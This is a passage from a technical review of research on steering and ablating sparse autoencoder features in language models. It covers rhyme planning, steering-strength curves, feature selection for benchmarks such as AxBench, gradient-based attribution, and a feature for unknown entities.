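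On 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves correctly, the test found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave neither label to the other 36. On the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions. The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word.

In one programming task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which it did with code containing the index "1". A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens before the index. Subtracting this feature made the model write a closing bracket instead of a comma, and it never wrote the sorting rule.

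This example also shows a weakness of the test. Once the bracket is closed, the model can't add a sorting rule inside it, so the "1" would have disappeared whatever made the model close it. Because the definition requires the next token to change, the test can't distinguish a plan from a feature that affects only the next token and thereby changes the text that follows. It would help to keep the original next token fixed and check whether the later word still changes.

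A comparison with the base model, from before instruction tuning, gives better evidence. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, some features promoted the correct next part of a formula, while others promoted a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made the model write the correct formula, which an edit that merely disrupted the text would be unlikely to do.

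### The next word instead of the rhyme

Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the couplet edits on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the version closest to the Claude experiment, the prompt ended at a line break and the model had to write the whole next line. At the line break, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and added one for a word with a different rhyme.

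In one Gemma model, the edit mainly changed the first word of the line instead of the rhyme. The added word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none of 720 without steering. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the added word and keeps the original rhyme. Lines ended in the new rhyme in 38 of 720 samples with the edit and 21 of 720 without it, and most of this small rise disappeared after Jacopin excluded lines that ended in the added word itself. The other models showed no clear change in rhyme either.

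Jacopin could change a rhyme by steering the features just before the rhyming word. The added word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. Random features never raised their own favoured word above 0.003 in either model. In five other pairings of a model and a transcoder, the target word stayed below 0.01.

Jacopin's features may not be the kind that Lindsey and colleagues edited. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing which features had contributed to a finished line, while Jacopin looked for features whose decoder directions promote rhyming words. Features with such decoder directions are likely to affect the next word wherever researchers add them.

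To avoid this problem, Jacopin also patched the line break without using any features. Two Gemma prompts were identical except for the last word before the line break, which set a different rhyme. Copying all activations at the line break from one prompt to the other, at every layer, changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The activations at the two line breaks differed, so the information was there to copy. But the original rhyming word was still in the prompt, and later layers could read the rhyme directly from it. The result shows that the line break can't override that word in this model, but it doesn't show whether the model uses both.

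Model size probably explains part of the difference from Claude. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) multiplied the activations of features for a new rhyming sound by 7 and changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The intermediate words changed too, although the study found little sign overall that these models work backwards from a planned ending. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, more clearly in larger models. In patching tests, however, only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Multiplying activations by 7 is a much stronger edit than patching, which copies natural activations, so it can change the rhyme even in a model that normally makes little use of the information.

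Model size may not be the whole explanation. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses average-difference directions and reports signs of planning in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. When Jacopin repeated its method on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60% to 30%, but the method gave no control over which word the model chose. Reducing how often lines rhyme is a weaker effect than making a line end in "green".

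Planning one word ahead seems easier than planning further ahead. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found that some models have features for an upcoming word, such as "accountant", that make them write "an" instead of "a" before it. It also found that even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets, though steering them towards a planned word can bring out some planning.

### Effect against strength

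As researchers raise the strength, steering usually has no visible effect at first, then the intended effect, and then produces incoherent text. A simple model explains the first two stages. Suppose two words compete, the target word's score starts g below the other's, and each unit of strength α closes the gap by k. The target's probability is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(g − kα))

Suppose the target word's score starts g = 6 below that of a single competing word, and each unit of steering strength narrows the gap by k = 2. The probability of choosing the target over its competitor is then 0.2% without steering, 2% at strength 1, 12% at strength 2, 50% at strength 3 and 88% at strength 4. Although each unit changes the scores by the same amount, someone reading the text would notice almost no effect until strength 2 or 3. A target word that starts further behind needs stronger steering, so this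 threshold depends on the prompt as well as the feature.

The model's output becomes incoherent when the added vector overwhelms the other information in the residual stream. Transformer layers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original activation and r times as long, rescaling shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + r²) of its usual size, which is 89% when r = 0.5, 71% when r = 1 and 32% when r = 3. At r = 3, the later layers receive a strong signal for one feature and a faint one for the grammar, the topic and the preceding words.

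A coffee-and-health feature in the Llama replication went through the last two stages within a narrow range of strengths. At strength 5, the model gave coffee as its favourite drink. At 6, it answered "a simple cup of hot tea" and mentioned coffee afterwards, and by 8 the grammar was breaking down. Other features in the same model had no visible effect below 10. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for "opposite of" with features for "synonym of" and had to set the new ones to 6 times their natural activation. The switch happened at about 4 times natural activation in English, French and Chinese.

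To find a useful strength, researchers have to measure both the intended effect and any damage to the model's other abilities. In a follow-up study, Anthropic researchers steered 29 features and found that scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed between strengths of −5 and 5. Ronge and colleagues point out that steering a feature that does nothing would also leave these scores unchanged.

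Not every feature follows the usual curve. Jacopin tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 100 and measured the probability of the target word. In some pairings of model and transcoder, the probability rose and levelled off. In others it rose and then fell, and in one it was highest at strength 1 and then declined. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25, so a single setting would have made some features look useless. Picking the best strength for each prompt after seeing the results overstates success, as in the chess experiments. He et al. avoided both problems by tuning the strength for each model on separate questions and then leaving it fixed.

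## Removing one feature from a language model

Raising a coffee feature can make Llama write about coffee, but researchers must ablate the feature to test whether the model needs it when it writes about coffee without steering.

### Features for a single word

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangular", so one can predict which output an ablation should change. If the model uses such a feature, removing it should lower the score the model gives that word.

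The study analysed 3.9 million SAE features in six language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The SAEs came from three families, each trained differently. The ablations used features whose decoder direction was much closer to one word's embedding than to any other word's. Each feature was removed wherever it was active in 4,096 short passages. As a control, random features with similar average activations were removed, and the score of the same word was measured.

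In 178 of the 208 layers tested, removing single-word features lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the controls did. The table gives the results for each model and SAE family.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Word roughly keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
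| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

The 86% is a share of layers, not of single ablations, and most of the effects were small. A fall of 0.1 in a word's score lowers its odds by about 10% if the other scores stay the same. Removing a feature changed the score by more than 0.1 for only 13% of the features for ordinary nouns, compared with 38% for function words such as "the" and 58% for numbers.

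The score is also a narrow measure of behaviour. A feature for "triangle" is often active on the word itself, where the model is predicting the next word. The test then measures how strongly the model predicts a second "triangle" immediately after the first, which is only weak evidence of whether it can still write sensibly about triangles.

In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as ablating one in the first quarter. Early ablations caused more disruption in later layers, partly because more layers follow them.

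Some of the effect in late layers follows almost directly from the model's design. Gemma models use the same vectors to read words and to score them for output, so subtracting a direction close to a word's vector just before the output directly lowers that word's score. Cho and colleagues tried to control for this by removing other features that point towards the word, but they found few that were equally close to it. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the nearest available controls lowered the score by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.475 for the single-word features. In layer 1 of Llama, the figures were 1.32 and 1.91, so the controls had about 70% of the single-word features' effect.

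### The same word in two dictionaries

The last column of the table shows how often the word stayed within about twice its original rank after the ablation. Cho and colleagues call this recovery, but they measured it by applying the model's output step at the edited layer, before later layers could repair the damage. A high figure therefore means other information in that layer still supports the word, which is a form of redundancy.

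LlamaScope features look highly redundant by this measure. However, the study used LlamaScope SAEs only on Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and it tested no other SAE family on those models, so the redundancy could come from either the models or the SAEs.

Two Gemma models have SAEs from two families, which allows a fairer comparison. Across 627 pairs of features for the same word, removing the BatchTopK feature changed the word's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for GemmaScope. The difference can be much larger for individual words. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the word's score by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

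The effect of removing a feature probably depends on how many features an SAE can use at once. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active features for each token. Removing a single-word feature lowered the score by an average of 0.152 with k = 25, but by only 0.036 with k = 100. When more features represent a token, each one contributes less. SAEs that use an activation threshold instead of a fixed number of features showed no such trend, so this can't explain every difference between families.

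The language model is identical in these comparisons, so whether a feature seems necessary depends partly on how the SAE divides the activations.

### Personas: steering works, ablation rarely does

*Many Are My Names* compares the default assistant in Gemma-3-4B with four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog) and with characters in stories. The researchers selected 529 SAE features from three layers and steered the model by raising and lowering each one. Raising one feature in layer 17 made the personas comfort the user and validate their feelings. Raising another, in layer 9, made the writing more literary, and lowering it brought back the assistant's usual voice.

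By contrast, ablating a single feature rarely changed the model's behaviour in the preliminary check mentioned earlier, for which the researchers give no figures. They suggest two reasons. An SAE may split one underlying feature among several entries, so removing one leaves the others in place. They assume about 2.5 entries per feature, based on measurements of other SAEs. The model may also get the same information from another token, where the ablated feature is not involved.

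*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of splitting in which two features had similar decoder directions but were active in different contexts. One was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Such splitting can explain why a behaviour survives elsewhere in a text after one feature is ablated, but not why it survives at a token where, of the two, only the ablated feature was active. For that, the model would need another copy of the information at the same token, or a way to get it from a different token.

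The comparison also favours steering, because features that steered poorly had already been excluded. The last step in choosing the 529 features kept only those whose steering effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts, for at least two of six combinations of prompt type and steering direction.

Ablation and negative steering also differ greatly in size. At every token, the researchers steered by twice the feature's peak activation. If a feature peaks at 100 and has an activation of 30 on the current token, ablation subtracts 30 times its decoder direction, while negative steering subtracts 200 times that direction. On a token where the feature is inactive, ablation changes nothing, but negative steering still subtracts the same amount.

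*Many Are My Names* warns that steering pushes activations outside their normal range. The researchers chose the steering strength to make effects easy to judge, so they interpret an effect's direction and consistency but not its size. Even consistency is weak evidence, because many random vectors passed the same steering test (36, 30 and 20 of the 50 tried in each of three layers). But most of them had different effects on different kinds of prompt, and none made a persona behave like the assistant.

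An experiment with weaker steering supports these results. The researchers took the eleven features that had restored assistant-like behaviour when lowered, and steered them again at a quarter and a half of the average peak activation. Raising the features moved the model's activations towards those of the personas, and lowering them moved the activations towards those of the assistant. The shifts were larger than those from random SAE features, after correcting for how closely each feature already pointed that way. Moderate steering therefore affected the model's internal state, but the experiment did not measure changes in the text.

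Lowering a feature can be more effective than raising it. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), lowering one feature made verbs singular more easily than raising it made them plural. In the maze result, by contrast, adding a connection worked better than removing one. Perhaps the language model uses the singular unless something marks the subject as plural, in which case removing the mark would be enough to make the verb singular.

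### One job, many outputs

If several features serve the same function, removing them together should impair the model more than removing one. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B. For each task, they looked for SAE features in layer 12 that were active on at least 90% of the examples just before the model answered, then removed the whole set at once. The table shows the results for a TopK SAE on questions the unedited model answered correctly. The controls are equally large sets of other features with similar activity.

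| Task | Features removed | Accuracy | Accuracy with control features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a random sequence earlier | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label the prompt attaches to certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Complete a rule about invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word, following examples | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The sets matter, but the test doesn't show that any single feature in them is necessary. The result also depended on the choice of SAE. With a ReLU SAE, which has no fixed limit on the number of active features, accuracy never fell below 71%.

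Removing more features doesn't always have a larger effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that affected a model's true-or-false answers, the number of flipped answers rose until they had removed about 96 features and then declined. Removing the last features pushed the answer the other way and partly cancelled the effect of removing the rest.

Hoang and colleagues then asked whether removing one feature has the same effect wherever it is active. Their method has four steps:

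1. Replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and record the score of every word in the vocabulary.
2. Do the same with one feature left out of the reconstruction.
3. Subtract the first set of scores from the second. The result is a vector Δ, with one number per word.
4. Repeat this in up to 64 contexts where the feature is active, and compare the directions of the vectors.

The main measure is the average cosine between the vectors from different contexts:

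C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs i ≠ k

A value of 1 means removing the feature always shifts the scores in the same direction. The method counts a feature as having one consistent effect only if the value is at least 0.8. Otherwise, it tests for looser patterns, such as vectors that all lie in a plane.

A feature can fail this test even if it serves the same function every time. For example, a feature might help the model copy a word from the prompt. If the vocabulary is just "apple" and "car", removing the feature might change the two scores by (−2, 0) when the word to copy is "apple" and by (0, −2) when it is "car". The cosine between these vectors is 0, even though the feature raised the correct word's score both times.

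Removing a feature always changes the activations along the same decoder direction, but the effects can differ because later layers combine the edited activations with the rest of the prompt, including the word to be copied.

Hoang and colleagues call features like this pointer-like, after the pointers in a computer program, which hold the location of a value. These features act as functions, and the researchers found them using the four tasks above. Value-like features act as concepts and stand for a fixed piece of information, such as the country France. The researchers found these by looking for features that control which country the model gives for a city. The table combines results from three SAEs and leaves out concept features that had an effect in too few contexts to judge.

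| Effect of removing the feature | Function features | Concept features |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| Some other regular pattern | 3 | 2,058 |
| No clear pattern | 233 | 8,549 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

In both groups, the effect of removing a feature rarely had a single consistent direction. Concept features showed some other regular pattern in 19% of cases, compared with 1% for the other group. Even for these, the effect usually spread over several directions. For example, removing a France feature might raise the score of another country in one sentence and the score of a different language in another.

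The prompts could account for some of the difference between the groups. The concept prompts are all about cities and their countries, while two of the function tasks use words drawn at random, so their correct answers have less in common. The measure may also exaggerate the inconsistency in both groups because it scales every Δ to the same length. A context where the removal barely changed anything therefore counts as much as one where it changed the answer.

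The distinction is still useful for steering. Adding a fixed vector for "France" is at least reasonable to try. But there is no reason to expect a fixed vector for copying to favour the same word in every prompt, because the word to copy depends on the prompt.

### Predicting side effects

Testing every feature in many contexts takes a lot of computation. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast the results from statistics that need no steering. The study used 300 SAE features from each of four models. Duan added one unit of each feature's decoder direction at the last token, so this was a test of steering and not of ablation, and measured two things:

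- Stability is the average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|, where Δᵢ is the change in the output scores in context i and Δ̄ is the average change. A high value means that the effects lie along one line.
- Spread is the number of SAE features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output scores. A low value means that the edit disturbs little else for the effect it has.

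The forecasts used statistics such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to its neighbours, how strongly that direction affects the output scores, and how often the feature is active together with others. In all four models, a combination of these statistics predicted the side effects better than the feature's frequency or typical activation did. Compared with frequency, the combination improved rank correlation by 0.19 in Gemma-2-2B and by 0.39 to 0.45 in the other three models.

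The best single predictor depended on the model. In GPT-2 Small, removing features with close neighbours changed more features in the later layer (correlation 0.47), as the overlap between neighbouring directions would suggest. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the strength of a feature's direct effect on the output scores best predicted how many later features changed (0.39 and 0.46). In Gemma, the length of the feature's encoder vector predicted a measure of stability that accounts for the effect's sign (0.35).

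Duan then used the forecasts to choose features that had not been used to fit them, and steered these features on new text. The table compares the features with the best and the worst forecasts. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Stability, best / worst forecast | Spread, best / worst forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
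| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214* | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212* | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The forecasts improved both measures only in GPT-2. In Llama, choosing by forecast cut the spread by about a quarter, which could be useful in practice, but made no clear difference to stability. In Gemma, it cut the spread by only 4%.

Stability was also low in Gemma and Llama, whichever features Duan chose. The Gemma features came from layer 12, where Hoang and colleagues also found few consistent effects, so the two studies had similar results even though one added features and the other removed them.

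Duan concludes that the method carries over between models but that no single predictor does. But Duan fitted a new forecast for each model, using features already steered in that model, so the study doesn't test whether a forecast fitted on GPT-2 would work on Llama. When Duan switched to Llama SAEs with four times as many features, the statistics still predicted side effects, but the benefit of choosing by forecast moved from spread to stability.

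The forecasts may also fail for stronger edits. When Duan repeated the GPT-2 test with edits twice as strong, the chosen features still had more stable effects, but their spread was no longer clearly lower.

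## Choosing which language-model feature to steer

Researchers can use Duan's forecasts to pick out features with tidy effects, but they first need a feature that produces the intended concept. They usually look for features that activate strongly on text about the concept, or search a public catalogue of labels that language models wrote from such activations. These methods often find a feature that detects the concept but has little effect when steered.

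A feature's encoder weights determine when it is active, but steering adds its decoder direction. Training optimizes that direction to help reconstruct the activations, regardless of how later layers use it. If the direction mainly represents the word the model has just read, adding it changes the model's record of its input, and the words it generates next may have little to do with the feature's label.

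### Input and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure detecting and producing separately. For each feature, they apply the model's final output step to the feature's decoder direction and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Both measurements use this list.

The input score measures how well this list matches the text that activates the feature. The researchers take up to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and note the token where its activation peaks in each one. Then

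input score = (peak tokens that are on the list) / (all peak tokens)

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature by 10 times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Because the vocabulary is so large, the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token. In practice, the score is therefore roughly the probability that steering makes the model write a listed word immediately.

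The table compares two features from Gemma 2, steered on a prompt that begins "She saw a".

| | "Primary" feature, layer 8 | "Hair" feature, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Moderate steering | a teacher who teaches her son | a girl in a crowd with messy hair |
| Strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

The first feature is active on the word "primary". Adding it makes the model continue as if it had just read that word, and a likely continuation is "school". The second feature makes the model write about hair, but none of the tokens on which it was most active were on the list of hair words. Someone searching for a hair feature by its activations would probably have missed it.

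Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Steering the few features that scored high on both often produced words associated with the intended word instead of the word itself. For example, steering a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

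Selecting features by output score made steering more effective. Without selection, a steered text of up to 20 tokens contained 0.5 to 0.6 listed words on average. Using only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. Using only features from late layers gave an average of about 0.8, so a preference for late layers doesn't fully explain the improvement from selecting by output score.

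Some of this gain comes from the test itself, because the output score and the measure of success are both based on the same word list. A fairer test would have a separate judge decide whether the concept appears in the text.

### The dispute over AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, provide such a test. Their benchmark compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering towards them. In the steering part, a model receives an ordinary instruction and has to follow it while bringing in a concept that is usually unrelated. A second language model rates the result 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

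score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score ranges from 0 to 2, and it is zero if the rating for concept, instruction or fluency is zero. In one of their tests, Jørgensen and Hansen steered an "alcohol" feature and asked Gemma for "good evening" in French. Gemma answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. The answer was rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When they steered a "China" feature, Gemma answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. That answer scored 0 because it ignored the instruction. A model that answers every question by describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge would also score 0.

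In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that SAE steering performed worse than much simpler methods. The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B at two layers. The first six rows are the original benchmark results, and the last two come from a rerun by Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
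| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting means telling the model to include the concept. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights, LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations, and ReFT-r1 learns a single steering direction from examples. SAE features scored less than a fifth as high as prompting, and lower than even the difference-of-averages directions.

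Arad and colleagues attribute poor SAE steering to the choice of features and report that selecting features by output score improves steering two- to threefold. This improvement is relative to the benchmark's published scores. Relative to their own rerun, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, repeating the test raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, a larger change than selection made. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the gap between the published and rerun scores.

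Dropping a feature also drops its concept from the SAE average, because the benchmark pairs each concept with one SAE feature. The scores for LoRA and the other methods still cover all the concepts. The higher SAE average doesn't help a user who needs one of the dropped concepts.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench with a different way of choosing and labelling features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched features to tags in three steps:

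1. For each feature and post, calculate the share of tokens on which the feature is active.
2. Predict that the post has a given tag if this share is above a threshold, and compare the predictions with the users' tags. The measure is an F1 score adjusted for how common each tag is.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

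They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature and scored it on held-out instructions. They say AxBench used one strength for all features.

With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, roughly 0.6 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen report their scores only in a chart. They concede that prompting still works better and that they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with public SAEs. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

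The match with LoRA is weaker evidence than it sounds, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench rather than from a run on the new labels. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so the new concepts are probably easier, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, which easier concepts alone would not explain. That gain is good evidence that the labels describe what the features do, and it implies that most of prompting's remaining lead comes from fluency and following the instruction.

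Their results also raise doubts about how much the output score contributes, because leaving it out of the selection lowered steering scores only slightly. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original catalogue labels. Matching activations to human tags therefore found useful features without testing their effect on the output. This may be because the method favours features that stay active throughout a post on a topic. The "primary" feature is active on a single word, so it would be unlikely to be selected.

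### Interpretability and usefulness

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs to test whether those with clearer features are also better for steering. The SAEs covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The interpretability score was the share of correct predictions. The AxBench procedure measured usefulness for steering on 100 features from each SAE.

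Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' rankings for interpretability and steering was 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, it means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, reaching 0.54 when about 50 features were active per token. At 520 active features it was −0.22, although chance could easily explain that negative value.

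These correlations compare whole dictionaries. They don't show whether the clearest features within one dictionary steer better than the vague ones.

Wang and colleagues then proposed their own rule for selecting features. It measures how much raising a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

ΔC = −log p_after + log p_before

where each p is the probability of the most likely token in that run, which need not be the same token. If the top probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, ΔC is −0.59. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, ΔC is +1.61. The rule looks for large changes in either direction and ignores which word the feature promotes. The table shows the average steering scores.

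| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, which is the difference between the two rules' percentage gains over no selection, averaged over the three models. Dividing the new rule's score by the output score's gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models. The new rule scored higher in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, but with one design in Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.143, compared with 0.389 for the output score. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which probably inflates the scores for their rule.

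Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, not distinguishable from zero. Once a researcher has tested which features affect the output, clear descriptions therefore give little help in choosing between SAEs.

An experiment with AI agents shows the same gap for individual features. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts in a dictionary of 131,072 features. The agents could write test sentences and see which features were active, but they could not steer. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 at separating texts about the concept from similar texts, close to the 98.92 scored by features that experts had chosen. For steering, the best agent scored 31.47 and the expert features scored 57.75, counting only gains beyond both the unsteered model and a random direction.

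We would expect this if a feature's activations are a good guide to what it detects but a poor guide to what the model produces when the feature is steered. However, the comparison somewhat favours the experts, because some of their features came from public steering presets, which people had already picked for their effects.

Before running the model, researchers can also use the SAE's weights to get some idea of which features will need less strength to steer. *Look Before You Steer* measured the smallest strength at which each feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose decoder directions were crowded by close neighbours tended to need less strength. At layer 20, the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. Crowding helped to rank the features, but it did not predict the strength each one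 needed.

### Association and intervention

The output score tests a feature on one neutral prompt, but a researcher may want to predict how an edit will affect a specific answer. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One uses association, meaning how the feature and the answer vary together across unedited prompts, and the other uses the network's response to a small change.

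Let F(h) be the log-probability of the correct answer given activations h, and let Δ(h) be the edit. For the association, Guo and colleagues fit a straight line across prompts that relates F to the activations' component along the feature's decoder direction d at the last token. If the line has slope β, then

probe-implied change = β · average of d·Δ(h)

with h and Δ taken at the last token. For the intervention, they calculate

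intervention attribution = average of Δ(h)·∇F(h)

where ∇F(h) is the gradient. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output responds to each number in the network, gives the gradient for all the activations together. One pass per prompt is therefore enough to predict the effect of editing any feature in the dictionary, whereas the output score needs a separate run for each feature.

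In the earlier example with two identical coordinates, the probe-implied change was 1 and the attribution was 0. The probe-implied change can also be 0 when the attribution is not, as when a researcher ablates a feature that is active only on an earlier word. Suppose, with invented numbers, a feature has an activation of 4 on "Turkey" and 0 on the last word, and each unit removed at "Turkey" raises the answer's log-probability by 0.05. The attribution is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The probe reads only the last word, where the edit changes nothing, so it predicts 0. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe missed a measurable attribution like this in about a third of the cases tested.

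Even when both predictions are non-zero, they can differ greatly in size. For a one-unit push along the feature's direction, the median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's prediction, depending on the model. This gap is plausible because prompts on which a feature is more active also differ in many other ways, and the probe's slope includes the effects of those differences, which editing one feature does not reproduce.

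Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A discovery method that ranks features by how their activations vary with the answer selected 39 features. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large. The gradient came close to predicting both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

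They then compared the attributions with the real effects of steering at three sizes of edit:

- For a small edit, a quarter of the feature's natural standard deviation, the median ratio of real to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models.
- For an edit scaled to the feature's highest observed activation, the attribution had the right sign for nearly every feature and was closer than the probe for almost all of them.
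- At five times that size, the real effect of most features differed from the attribution by more than half.

The earlier two-word model of steering strength shows why large edits are harder to predict. In that model, the gap starts at 6 and closes by 2 per unit of strength. The gradient at the start predicts that the word's log-probability will rise by 2.0 at strength 1 and by 8.0 at strength 4. The actual rises are 2.0 and 5.9, because a probability can't go above 1. Real networks have many other sources of curvature. The best-known steering demonstrations on Claude set features to 5 or 10 times their highest activation, where the gradient from one backward pass no longer predicts the effect reliably.

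Attribution was also better for choosing features. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues steered with edits scaled to each feature's highest activation and checked which measure ranked the feature with the largest effect first. Attribution did so in 16, the discovery method in 3 and the size of the probe's slope in 1. However, attribution needs a specific answer with a measurable probability. All the tasks in the study had one, such as a capital city or the result of a sum, but someone who wants a model to write about coffee would first have to choose a suitable measure.

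### A feature that detects unknown entities

Reducing hallucination, where a language model states something false as if it were true, seems a good use for steering. If a feature is active when a question is about a person or place the model hasn't learned about, raising that feature's activation might make the model decline to answer instead of making something up. The model would be better calibrated if it declined more of these questions while still answering those about people and places it has learned about.

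Vicentino tried this on Qwen3.6-27B in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026). The best SAE feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. AUROC is the probability that the feature ranks a random entity of one kind above a random entity of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two probes trained with labels scored 0.859 and 0.887, but their differences from the SAE feature were not statistically significant.

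Steering this feature alone had no effect on how well the model's refusals were calibrated. Vicentino then ablated 200 features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. This changed the model's behaviour by 4 to 8 standard deviations more than ablating random sets of 200 did, so the set seemed to include something that controls refusal.

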